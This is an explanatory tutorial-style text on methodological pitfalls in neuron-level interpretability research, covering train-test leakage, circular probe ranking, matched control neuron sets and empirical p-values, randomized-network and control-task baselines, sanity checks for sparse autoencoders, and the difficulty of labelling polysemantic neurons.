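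Different questions in the training and test sets can be about the same person. If a model is usually wrong about an obscure composer, a probe can learn to recognize the composer in training and then score well on test questions about the same person. Researchers should therefore put all the questions about one person in either the training set or the test set, and do the same with questions about one fact and sentences built from one template.

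Leaks can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses a dataset of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test member the training member's label, and accuracy in one layer was 24%. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56%. Anyone who used the leaky scores to choose a layer could have chosen a bad one.

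A neuron can seem to explain a behavior when it only detects differences in wording or length between the labeled groups. Our invented company recorded activations just before the reply started. If it had averaged them over the reply, a neuron for the word "sorry" would have predicted apologies almost perfectly, and the result would have been uninformative. If made-up answers run longer than true ones, any neuron that tracks position in the text will look like a hallucination neuron. If most of the "safe" examples are refusals that open with the same phrase, a neuron that detects the phrase will look like a safety neuron. Researchers can match the two groups on length and wording, or at least train a probe on length alone and measure how much the neurons add to its accuracy.

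**Questions the model saw in training.** Popular test sets circulate online, so a model may have met the questions, and even the answers, many times. Familiarity affects what a model answers. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, gave three models extra training on facts about 50 pairs of invented people and varied how often one fact appeared. The more often it appeared, the more the models favored the person it belonged to. A neuron that separates right from wrong answers on an old benchmark may therefore be tracking familiarity. The remedy is to write new questions after the model's training data ends, or to invent the people and facts. (Testing the detector on a new subject is a harder test again.)

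Running the whole analysis on shuffled labels is an easy way to catch some of these errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that its detectors fell to chance on shuffled labels and stayed within 0.06 of chance on random features. In the noise example, this check would have exposed the circular selection, because the shuffled labels would also have given 84%. To catch the leak between answers to the same question, researchers need to shuffle whole questions. Shuffling labels between single answers breaks the link between those answers, which removes the leak from the shuffled run, so the check misses it. No shuffle can reveal that the labels depend on length, because that relation is real.

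### When the probe that ranks the neurons also grades them

A test can be circular even when it uses held-out data. Antverg and Belinkov found that researchers commonly trained a probe, used it to rank the neurons, then gave the same probe only the top few and treated its accuracy as the quality of the ranking. But that accuracy also depends on the quality of the probe, so it can make a ranking look better or worse than it is.

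To separate the two, they swapped rankings between probes. They compared three ranking methods:

- LINEAR, based on the method of Dalvi and colleagues, ranks neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
- GAUSSIAN assumes that each neuron's values follow a normal distribution, and adds neurons one at a time, always taking the one that most improves its own predictions.
- PROBELESS, the simple difference of averages, uses no probe.

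They used each of the three rankings forwards and backwards, added a random order, and gave all seven rankings to both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, covering nine languages and 13 properties.

In almost half of the combinations, every forward ranking beat the random order, which beat every backward ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even backward rankings than the linear probe did with its own top neurons, and sometimes the reverse was true. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe also did better with GAUSSIAN's ranking than with its own.

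Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorization. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and tested how well the probes could learn it. The gap between performance on real labels and on random ones was smaller for the Gaussian probe. The rankings still had some value, since within a given probe the forward order usually did better than the random one.

They also asked whether the model uses the information the probe detects. They changed the top-ranked neurons and counted how often the model produced the same word with only the intended property altered, such as "made" for "makes". As in the Spanish gender example, setting neurons to zero did little, and they could often zero 200 to 400 of the 768 without affecting the output. They therefore relied on shifting neurons towards the opposite average. The table gives results for the last layer of multilingual BERT, with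 the number of neurons beyond which further changes stopped helping in brackets.

| Property | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | PROBELESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

GAUSSIAN was the best ranking for probes with few neurons but usually the worst here, so Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same.

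That seems right, but the test favored PROBELESS. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two averages, and PROBELESS picks the neurons with the largest differences, so it tends to produce a larger intervention with the same number of neurons. Also, in a second multilingual model, XLM-R, LINEAR did about as well as PROBELESS overall, and it did better for English tense in the middle layer, by 34% to 9%. The results are therefore good evidence that probing accuracy is a poor guide to what a model uses, but weaker evidence that a difference of averages is a good guide.

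Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on current models, but newer results also indicate that models can encode information without fully using it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) compared probe scores for grammaticality with the log-probabilities that six models gave the same sentences, and found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.40. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. For several models, a linear probe on one layer agreed with human judges better than the model's own answer did.

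One response is to rank neurons by their effect on the output instead of by what a probe can read from them. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) measures how the output responds to changes in a neuron's activation. Probes built on these measurements did better than activation-based ones on tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, which suggests that the two approaches measure different things. *NEAT* (2025) compares several such scores, including how far the log-probability of the model's top-ranked word falls when a neuron is switched off. These rankings come closer to supporting a causal claim, but they are just as open to circular selection, so a neuron chosen for its effect on one set of prompts still has to be tested on another.

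## Do the selected neurons beat a fair set of other neurons?

Suppose the company's researchers have avoided all the errors described so far, and switching off the 20 apology neurons still reduces needless apologies. Switching off a different 20 might do the same. The obvious check is to switch off 20 random neurons, and many papers report that their selected neurons did better than a random set. The strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers drew the random set.

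### Why random neurons can be an easy opponent

Setting a neuron to zero has no effect if it was already at zero, and neurons differ greatly in how active they are. Wilam (2026) points out in *Calibrated concept profiles* that one neuron's activation may usually be near 0 and another's near 3, and that one may vary by tenths and another by tens.

Suppose nine in ten neurons are almost inactive on customer messages. A random set of 20 will then contain about two active neurons. The 20 apology neurons are probably all active, because a neuron that never responds to the messages can't get a high score. The researchers would in effect be comparing the removal of 20 active neurons with the removal of about two.

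Random sets are a much harder baseline to beat in detection claims, because many neurons carry some information about almost any behavior. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), which studies made-up medical answers, random sets of neurons reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.86. An AUROC of 0.85 for the apology probe would mean little if 20 random neurons reached 0.82.

*NeuroActiSep* (2026), a hallucination detector, has a more thorough comparison. For each list length from 4 to 256 neurons, it tests the selected neurons against 250 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the average random set in every model and at every length. On other data, the neurons selected in the model Qwen never beat that average. A few hundred random neurons also recovered much of the signal, so the paper treats its selected neurons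 as an efficient summary, not the only neurons with the information.

Ablating random neurons can also impair a model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) replaced the 1% of units most responsive to grammar with their average values, which reduced accuracy on grammatical judgments by 7.88%. Doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), disturbing units selected for their role in language made a model's errors resemble those of people with aphasia, but disturbing the same number of random units produced an equally close match overall.

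### Control sets from weak to strong

Control neurons can rule out a rival explanation only if they share the property that the explanation depends on. For example, if the selected neurons might matter only because they are large, the control neurons must also be large.

| Control set | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random neurons from the whole model | Losing any neurons in this number has the same effect |
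| Random neurons from the same layers and modules (attention or MLP) | The location matters, not the particular neurons |
| Neurons with similar weights | The selected neurons have unusually large weights |
| Neurons with similar activations or outputs | The ablation simply removes more of the signal |
| The neurons most correlated with the selected ones | Near-duplicates would do just as well |
| Neurons chosen by a rival ranking | Another sensible method finds an equally good set |

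Studies often match control neurons to the selected ones by their weights. *DV-Lens* (2026) intervened on selected columns of a model's weight matrices, and on other columns from the same matrices with a similar weight norm (the length of the column as a vector). The intervention succeeded in 30.82% of cases for the selected columns and 3.13% for the controls. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of "keystone neurons", includes controls from the same layer and module, as well as neurons with large weights.

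But similar weights don't guarantee a similar intervention. Zeroing a neuron removes its activation a times its output weights v, a vector of length |a| × ‖v‖. Two neurons with equal output weights can differ a hundredfold in activation. A fair comparison therefore matches neurons on |a| × ‖v‖, measured on the tokens where the ablation takes place.

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) shows how carefully matched controls can still make a comparison unfair. It compared sparse autoencoder features that predict brain activity with control features that had similar firing rates and average activations. The paper matched the features on activations averaged over the time windows of a brain scan but ablated them on single tokens, where the controls were less active. Ablating the controls therefore removed less activation than ablating the selected features did.

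When an intervention shifts activations instead of zeroing them, the control neurons should be shifted by a matching amount. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) moved each language-specific neuron to its average value on other languages. The controls were random neurons in the same layers, shifted by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the controls caused about 1% as much damage as shifting the language-specific neurons, and harmed the target language no more than the others. This is strong evidence that shifting arbitrary neurons doesn't produce the same effect. However, the shifts were matched in units of each neuron's own standard deviation, so a control neuron whose activation hardly varies will hardly move in absolute terms.

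### How many control sets are enough?

One random set may be unusually harmless or unusually harmful, so researchers should draw many and see where the selected set ranks. If they draw B control sets, the empirical p-value is

p = (1 + number of control sets at least as extreme) / (B + 1)

A control set is "at least as extreme" if its effect is at least as large as the selected set's. If the selected set is no different from the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 sets, so it ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1). The 1 in the numerator counts the selected set itself and prevents a p-value of zero.

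The number of control sets limits how small p can get. With 20 sets, p can't go below 1/21, or 0.048, and if one control matches the selected set, p rises to 0.095. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 features linked to self-correction and compared them with three random sets, matched in how often and how strongly the features fire. Only ablating the selected features reduced self-correction. Matched random sets are a good kind of control, but three of them can't give a p-value below 0.25, so the argument depends on the size of the gap. *DV-Lens* drew only one control set for each of its many comparisons, and notes that its overall gap therefore does not measure how much random sets vary.

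Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code-writing model with 147,456 feed-forward neurons, shows why the number matters. For each Python construct, Wilam compared neuron activations at the construct's keyword, such as "for" at the start of a loop, with activations at the same word in other roles, such as inside a comment. Wilam divided each neuron's difference by its usual spread and called the top 5%, or 7,373 neurons, the construct's carriers.

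In the prompts for 16 constructs, Python's grammar fixes the next token at certain positions. Wilam zeroed the carriers and measured how much the model's loss rose there. The loss, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. A rise of 0.40 nats multiplies that probability by 0.67.

| Training tokens seen by the model | Median extra loss compared with the average random set | Constructs above the random average | Constructs significant on their own |
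|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 nats | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 nats | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The second and third columns use 200 random sets of the same size as the carrier set. The last column uses 320 and applies Holm's procedure to the 16 tests, so the strictest threshold is 0.05/16, or 0.003125. With 320 sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/321, or 0.003115, just below that threshold. With 200 sets, the lowest possible p-value would have been about 0.005, and no construct could have passed, however large its effect.

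At the last checkpoint, 14 constructs beat the average random set, but only eight were individually significant. This is partly because the damage from random sets had a long tail. Most sets did little damage, but a few happened to include neurons the model relies on heavily. Wilam reports that the spread kept growing with more draws, which rules out the common shortcut of drawing a few sets and counting how many standard deviations the selected set lies above their mean. The empirical p-value avoids this problem because it depends only on ranks.

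For some constructs, the effect is far too large to be chance. Ablating the carriers of "try" raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than ablating an average random set, which makes the correct token about 380 times less probable. But the random sets matched the carriers only in number, and Wilam notes that ablating neurons with larger activations tends to raise the loss more. The study's usual method selects neurons by comparing each one's activation with its normal value at the same kind of position in the code. When Wilam ignored position in this comparison, the selection included more neurons whose activations are large only because of their position, and the median extra loss at the last checkpoint rose from 0.40 to 0.73 nats.

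The carriers of the "for" loop also tend to be carriers of many other constructs, so some may matter for Python code in general. Zeroing the carriers of one construct and measuring the loss on another would test this, and would be a stricter comparison than uniform random sets, however many are drawn.

### When size is the whole explanation

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes a case where a weak control suggested the wrong conclusion. The paper studies channels, the individual coordinates of a token's vector. In many models, a few channels take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at one uninformative token such as the first.

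Researchers tested whether training treats the largest channel specially in a model with 51 million parameters. They doubled the weights that write to this channel, resumed training for 300 steps and checked whether the channel returned to its former size. They also set the weights to zero to see whether training would rebuild the channel. Both responses were stronger than in a random channel whose weights had a similar norm, which suggested that training regulates the largest channel in particular.

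The random channel, however, had a much smaller activation. For a fairer comparison, McClendon and his coauthors scaled up the 16 largest channels together, so that the overall size of the token's vector increased as much as it had when they doubled the largest channel. Training removed 71% of the excess, compared with 73% for the largest channel alone and about 20% for a small random channel. The response therefore seems to depend on the overall size of the vector.

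Because the 16 channels include the largest one, this comparison doesn't test its peers separately. The model's normalization layer allows a separate test, because it multiplies each channel by a learned factor. The factors for the eight largest channels all lie between 0.65 and 0.84, while a typical channel's is about 1.25. The largest channel's factor, 0.69, is therefore low compared with a typical channel's but not unusual among the eight largest.

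McClendon and colleagues also warn that a fair control may not exist. Their small model had other channels of nearly the same size, but in fully trained Pythia models a few channels are far larger than the rest. In Pythia-410m, the largest gap between neighbors in the size ranking was about 17-fold by the end of training. Their conclusion therefore may not hold for such models. The company would have the same difficulty if its apology neurons were the 20 most active in the network. One way around it would be to reduce those neurons only partly, so that the ablation removes as much signal as ablating the controls does.

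### An effect that survives matching

Other effects remain when the controls are of similar size. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan". They ablated each feature and measured the change in the word's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the word's probability. For comparison, they drew five other features from the same autoencoder whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

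They repeated this in 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. In 178 of them, ablating the single-word features lowered the score significantly more than ablating the controls, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In Gemma-2-2B they also sorted the features by activation size. The difference was largest among the strongest quarter but still clear among the weakest, so size explains only part of the effect.

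Even these controls may have been too easy to beat. Cho and his coauthors measured them at the tokens where the single-word feature was active, and a control with a similar average activation when active could be inactive at those tokens. There is also little reason to expect such a control to affect the score for "Manhattan". In Gemma-2-2B, a typical control changed the score by only 0.00006. The single-word features also had small effects in that model. The median effect was to lower the score by 0.002 to 0.005, depending on the autoencoder, which changes the odds of the word by half a percent or less.

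The researchers had selected each single-word feature because its output direction resembles the vector the model uses to represent the word. Any feature pointing that way might lower the score, so a second, stricter control compared the single-word features with the other features whose directions came closest. The difference was still significant in eight of nine layers.

The effect sizes are more mixed than that count suggests. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the single-word features lowered the score by 0.475 on average and the controls by 0.035. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the drops were 1.91 and 1.32, so the controls, which only pointed in a similar direction, had about 70% of the effect. Cho and colleagues could rarely find close matches, and the Llama controls typically fell short by 0.51 in cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Closer matches might have narrowed the gap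 further. The single-word features seem to matter beyond their size, but in some layers much of their effect comes from a direction that other features partly share.

### Near-duplicates and rival rankings

Comparing the selected neurons with a set matched on size and direction doesn't show whether they are the only ones that would work. Cavus and colleagues found that most selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the network. Researchers can replace each selected neuron with its most correlated counterpart and repeat the ablation. If the effect is the same, the evidence still supports the causal claim, but not the claim that the behavior is localized to the selected neurons.

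Comparing the selected neurons with those ranked highest by another method tests whether the selection method adds anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after writing out its reasoning. They ablated these shared features during the direct answer and measured how much the answer's probability fell. The table gives averages over layers for LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

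| Features ablated | Fall in probability, Qwen3-8B | Fall in probability, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Random unshared features | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Unshared features, matched in total size | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| The same number of features, chosen for the largest activations | 0.68 | 0.16 |

The paper describes the effect of the random and size-matched controls as close to zero, but in Llama they had almost half the effect of the shared features. The controls were also at a disadvantage because there were too few other features to match the shared ones in number, and perhaps in total size. In Llama, about 13 of the 18 features active during a direct answer were shared, which left only four or five for the controls. In Qwen, 61 of 100 were shared, which left 39.

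Taking the largest features worked slightly better than taking the shared ones. Wang and colleagues call this ranking by size an upper bound and argue that the shared features have nearly as much effect even though they weren't chosen for size. But the two sets overlap. Any two sets of 61 features from the same 100 have at least 22 in common, and these two probably have many more, since a strongly active feature is likely to be active in both conditions. Ablating small shared features and large unshared ones separately would show whether being shared matters apart from size.

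## Would the same method find such neurons in an untrained network?

Control neurons come from the same trained network as the selected ones, so they can't show whether the network learned anything relevant to the behavior. The search might find 20 good neurons in any network with the same architecture. To check this, researchers can replace the network's weights with random numbers and rerun the whole analysis.

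For the apology neurons, the test would go like this:

1. Give every weight in the chatbot a random value, but keep the number and size of the layers.
2. Run the same 2,000 messages through this network and record the activations of its 300,000 neurons. Keep the old labels, which record whether the trained chatbot apologized.
3. Select the top 20 neurons, train a probe on them and compute its AUROC on held-out messages.
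4. Repeat with new random weights, perhaps 100 times, and see where the trained network's AUROC ranks among the results. The empirical p-value works as it does for control sets.

Suppose the random networks typically reach 0.80. They haven't learned anything about apologies, but they still turn different words into different activations, so some of their neurons will happen to respond more to "unacceptable" than to "thanks". The chatbot's 0.85 would then mostly reflect the wording of the messages.

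This null suits detection claims, but it can't check the ablation result, because a random network outputs gibberish and there are no apologies for ablation to remove. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for such tests but also calls them a low bar. Beating random networks shows that training made a difference, but it doesn't show that these 20 neurons matter more than others.

### What to randomize

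Researchers can randomize different parts of the analysis, and each choice answers a different question.

| What changes | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Architecture and inputs | Did training add anything? |
| All the weights except the embeddings (the learned vector for each token) | What the model learned about single tokens | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
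| The weights of one block | The rest of the network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| The axes of the activations, by a random rotation | All the information in the layer | Are single neurons special, or would arbitrary directions do as well? |
| The labels | The network and its activations | Would the search find something if the labels were unrelated to the activations? |

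The rotation is especially relevant to claims about a few neurons because it turns each coordinate into a weighted mixture of all the old ones. An ordinary linear probe on the whole layer can do just as well afterwards, because the rotation loses no information. But the 20 best coordinates are now arbitrary mixtures of neurons. If they predict apologies as well as the 20 best neurons did, there is little reason to single out the neurons. The test also takes little compute, because researchers can rotate activations they have already stored.

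### Control tasks

An older approach randomizes the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe can score well by learning the task itself, regardless of what the model's representations encode. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

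A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones. The more powerful probe's 0.1-point gain on the real tags may therefore come from its ability to memorize.

They also tested an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The table gives the results for linear probes.

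| Activations | Accuracy on parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than a probe on an untrained network. But the second layer's probe has higher selectivity, which shows that word identity is harder to read from that layer than from the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the second layer's probe must rely on something the model computed, while the untrained network's probe relies on recognizing words. A trained and an untrained network can therefore get the same score for different reasons.

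Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticize control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* because pure memorization is the best strategy for them, which makes them a poor imitation of real language. The word "love", for example, is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes models with prompts instead of a separate classifier, the prompting method scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

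A control can be designed to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

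### Three probes against 100 random networks

Méloux and colleagues, who found uncorrected correlations with sentiment in a random BERT, also ran a formal version of the test. They trained probes for three properties on a trained model and on 100 randomized copies of it.

The sentiment probes used BERT's activations averaged over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks, although the advantage over them grew in the later layers. The random networks probably did well because their average activation is roughly a scrambled word count, and word counts reveal a lot about whether a review is positive. Averaging also discards much of the information about word order, so this setup probably makes it hard for a trained network to do much better.

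In the part-of-speech test, which used 500 sentences and a probe on each token, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. Their margin over the random networks was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The smaller margin makes sense because most words have one usual part of speech, and even a random network preserves much of a word's identity.

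**Places.** They used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, as it processed the places' names. Here they randomized the transformer blocks but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning that the probe explained 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random blocks reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. Trained blocks did slightly better than random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the random networks' standard deviation. The blocks seem to learn something about geography, but if they had been compared only with guessing, information already in the embeddings would have been attributed to them too.

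Méloux and colleagues warn that a layer can fail the test and still contain the information. Much part-of-speech information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training adds. That addition matters for a claim that certain neurons compute sentiment, but less for a detector, which can use information from any source.

With 100 random networks, the p-value can't go below 0.0099, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042 for BERT's 12 layers. A solution that takes little compute is to compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network.

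Some claims easily pass the test of repeating the search on an untrained network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for small groups of coordinates in a model's token vectors that detect a given concept, which is close to a search for neurons. The paper repeated the search on untrained versions of three models and counted how many of 175 features reached a score of 0.75.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, untrained | Features found in the untrained model |
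|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The untrained networks score above 0.5, the level of guessing. The paper attributes this to similarities between token embeddings that persist through random layers. It tested only one random version of each model, so the results don't show how much scores vary between random networks. But the gaps between trained and untrained scores are large, so the search is unlikely to find these features in just any network.

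### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders need this test too, because a feature with a clear meaning looks like something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three randomized versions:

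- the model's weights before any training
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept

As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

The features were graded by automated interpretability, in which a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens in other passages activate the feature. For Pythia-6.9b, the AUROCs of the trained and randomized models largely overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained models had a clearer lead at the smallest model sizes.

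Many features in random networks respond to a single token, such as "trainers" or "Fest". These features score well because they are easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

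Sparse autoencoder researchers made much the same point when the first version appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Leo Gao, first author of *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, blamed the evaluation methods and bet that features from random networks would be much worse on inspection. Another reply noted that Anthropic had run the same control on a one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic found many single-token features in the random model but could not make sense of most of the others.

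In the revised paper, Heap and colleagues largely agree with their critics. The new title is about the metrics, and they say they do not claim that autoencoders fail to capture what trained models learn. Their result still rules out the common argument that a high average interpretability score shows that the features reflect learned computation.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is on an input, and a decoder, which stores the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. Their three baselines restrict what these parts can learn:

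- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so training can change only the thresholds for activation and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.

The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Probe accuracy is the accuracy of the single feature that best separates the examples of a concept, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score averages how well changing features alters a target fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, and how well it preserves other facts, such as that Parisians speak French.

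| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy with one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing. They made 30 comparisons per measure, across three layers, two types of autoencoder and five baselines, which include different random starting values. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each version had only three training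 runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that trained autoencoders and baselines perform equally well.

The editing results depend heavily on which baseline is used. Trained autoencoders never significantly beat the soft-frozen decoder, but they beat the fully frozen baselines in 20 of 24 comparisons. Even an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it perfectly preserves the other facts. One frozen baseline in Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained autoencoder. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore a poor score.

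The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of its 73,728 directions starts within the allowed distance of a given true feature is below one in 10³¹⁵. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length, and the encoder is free to learn. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned component to 0.31 times the direction's length, the editing score fell only to 0.68. This supports fairly well their main point that an autoencoder can get a good editing score with mostly random directions.

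The probing result matters most for claims about single features. A paper may report that one feature detects a concept with 72% accuracy, but the best feature from an autoencoder with random directions may reach 69%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

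Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than of sparse autoencoders themselves. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* supports this reading with an audit of SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of its measures, neither in the table above, performed so badly that Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed, and even the most reliable, a version of sparse probing, distinguished poorly between variants of the same type of autoencoder. A gap as small as 0.69 to 0.72 may therefore be weak evidence of which features are better.

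## Does a neuron mean what its label says?

Suppose one of the company's apology neurons is most active on messages about late parcels. The researchers label it "delivery complaints" and conclude that the chatbot apologizes because it has detected a delivery complaint. Most readers will remember the label, but the tests described so far can't show that it is right, even if they show that the neuron predicts apologies.

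### Why one neuron can have several meanings

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The network gives each concept a direction, meaning a particular mix of activations, and lets the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five concepts in two numbers. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

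To see what this does to neurons, treat the two numbers as two neurons and give the concepts names:

| Concept in the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dates | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Football | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| French | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Recipes | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer can detect a concept by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. For a text about songs, this gives 1 for songs, 0.31 for dates and recipes, and −0.81 for football and French. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves only songs. But a text about songs and football produces activations of 0.19 and 0.59, which give 0.62 for dates and only 0.19 each for songs and football. Superposition therefore works well only if concepts rarely occur together.

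Neuron B has no single correct label. It is most active on dates, but in a collection of texts without dates, its top examples would all be about football.

Elhage and his coauthors say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than superposition. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce them even when there are more neurons than concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also warns that finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove superposition.

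### The trouble with top examples

Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with several datasets. The neurons they studied were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token representing the whole sentence.

Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have found a convincing label.

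To check whether this was typical, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences:

| Sentences shown | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% of 25 | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% of 33 | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 14% of 29 | 5.1 |

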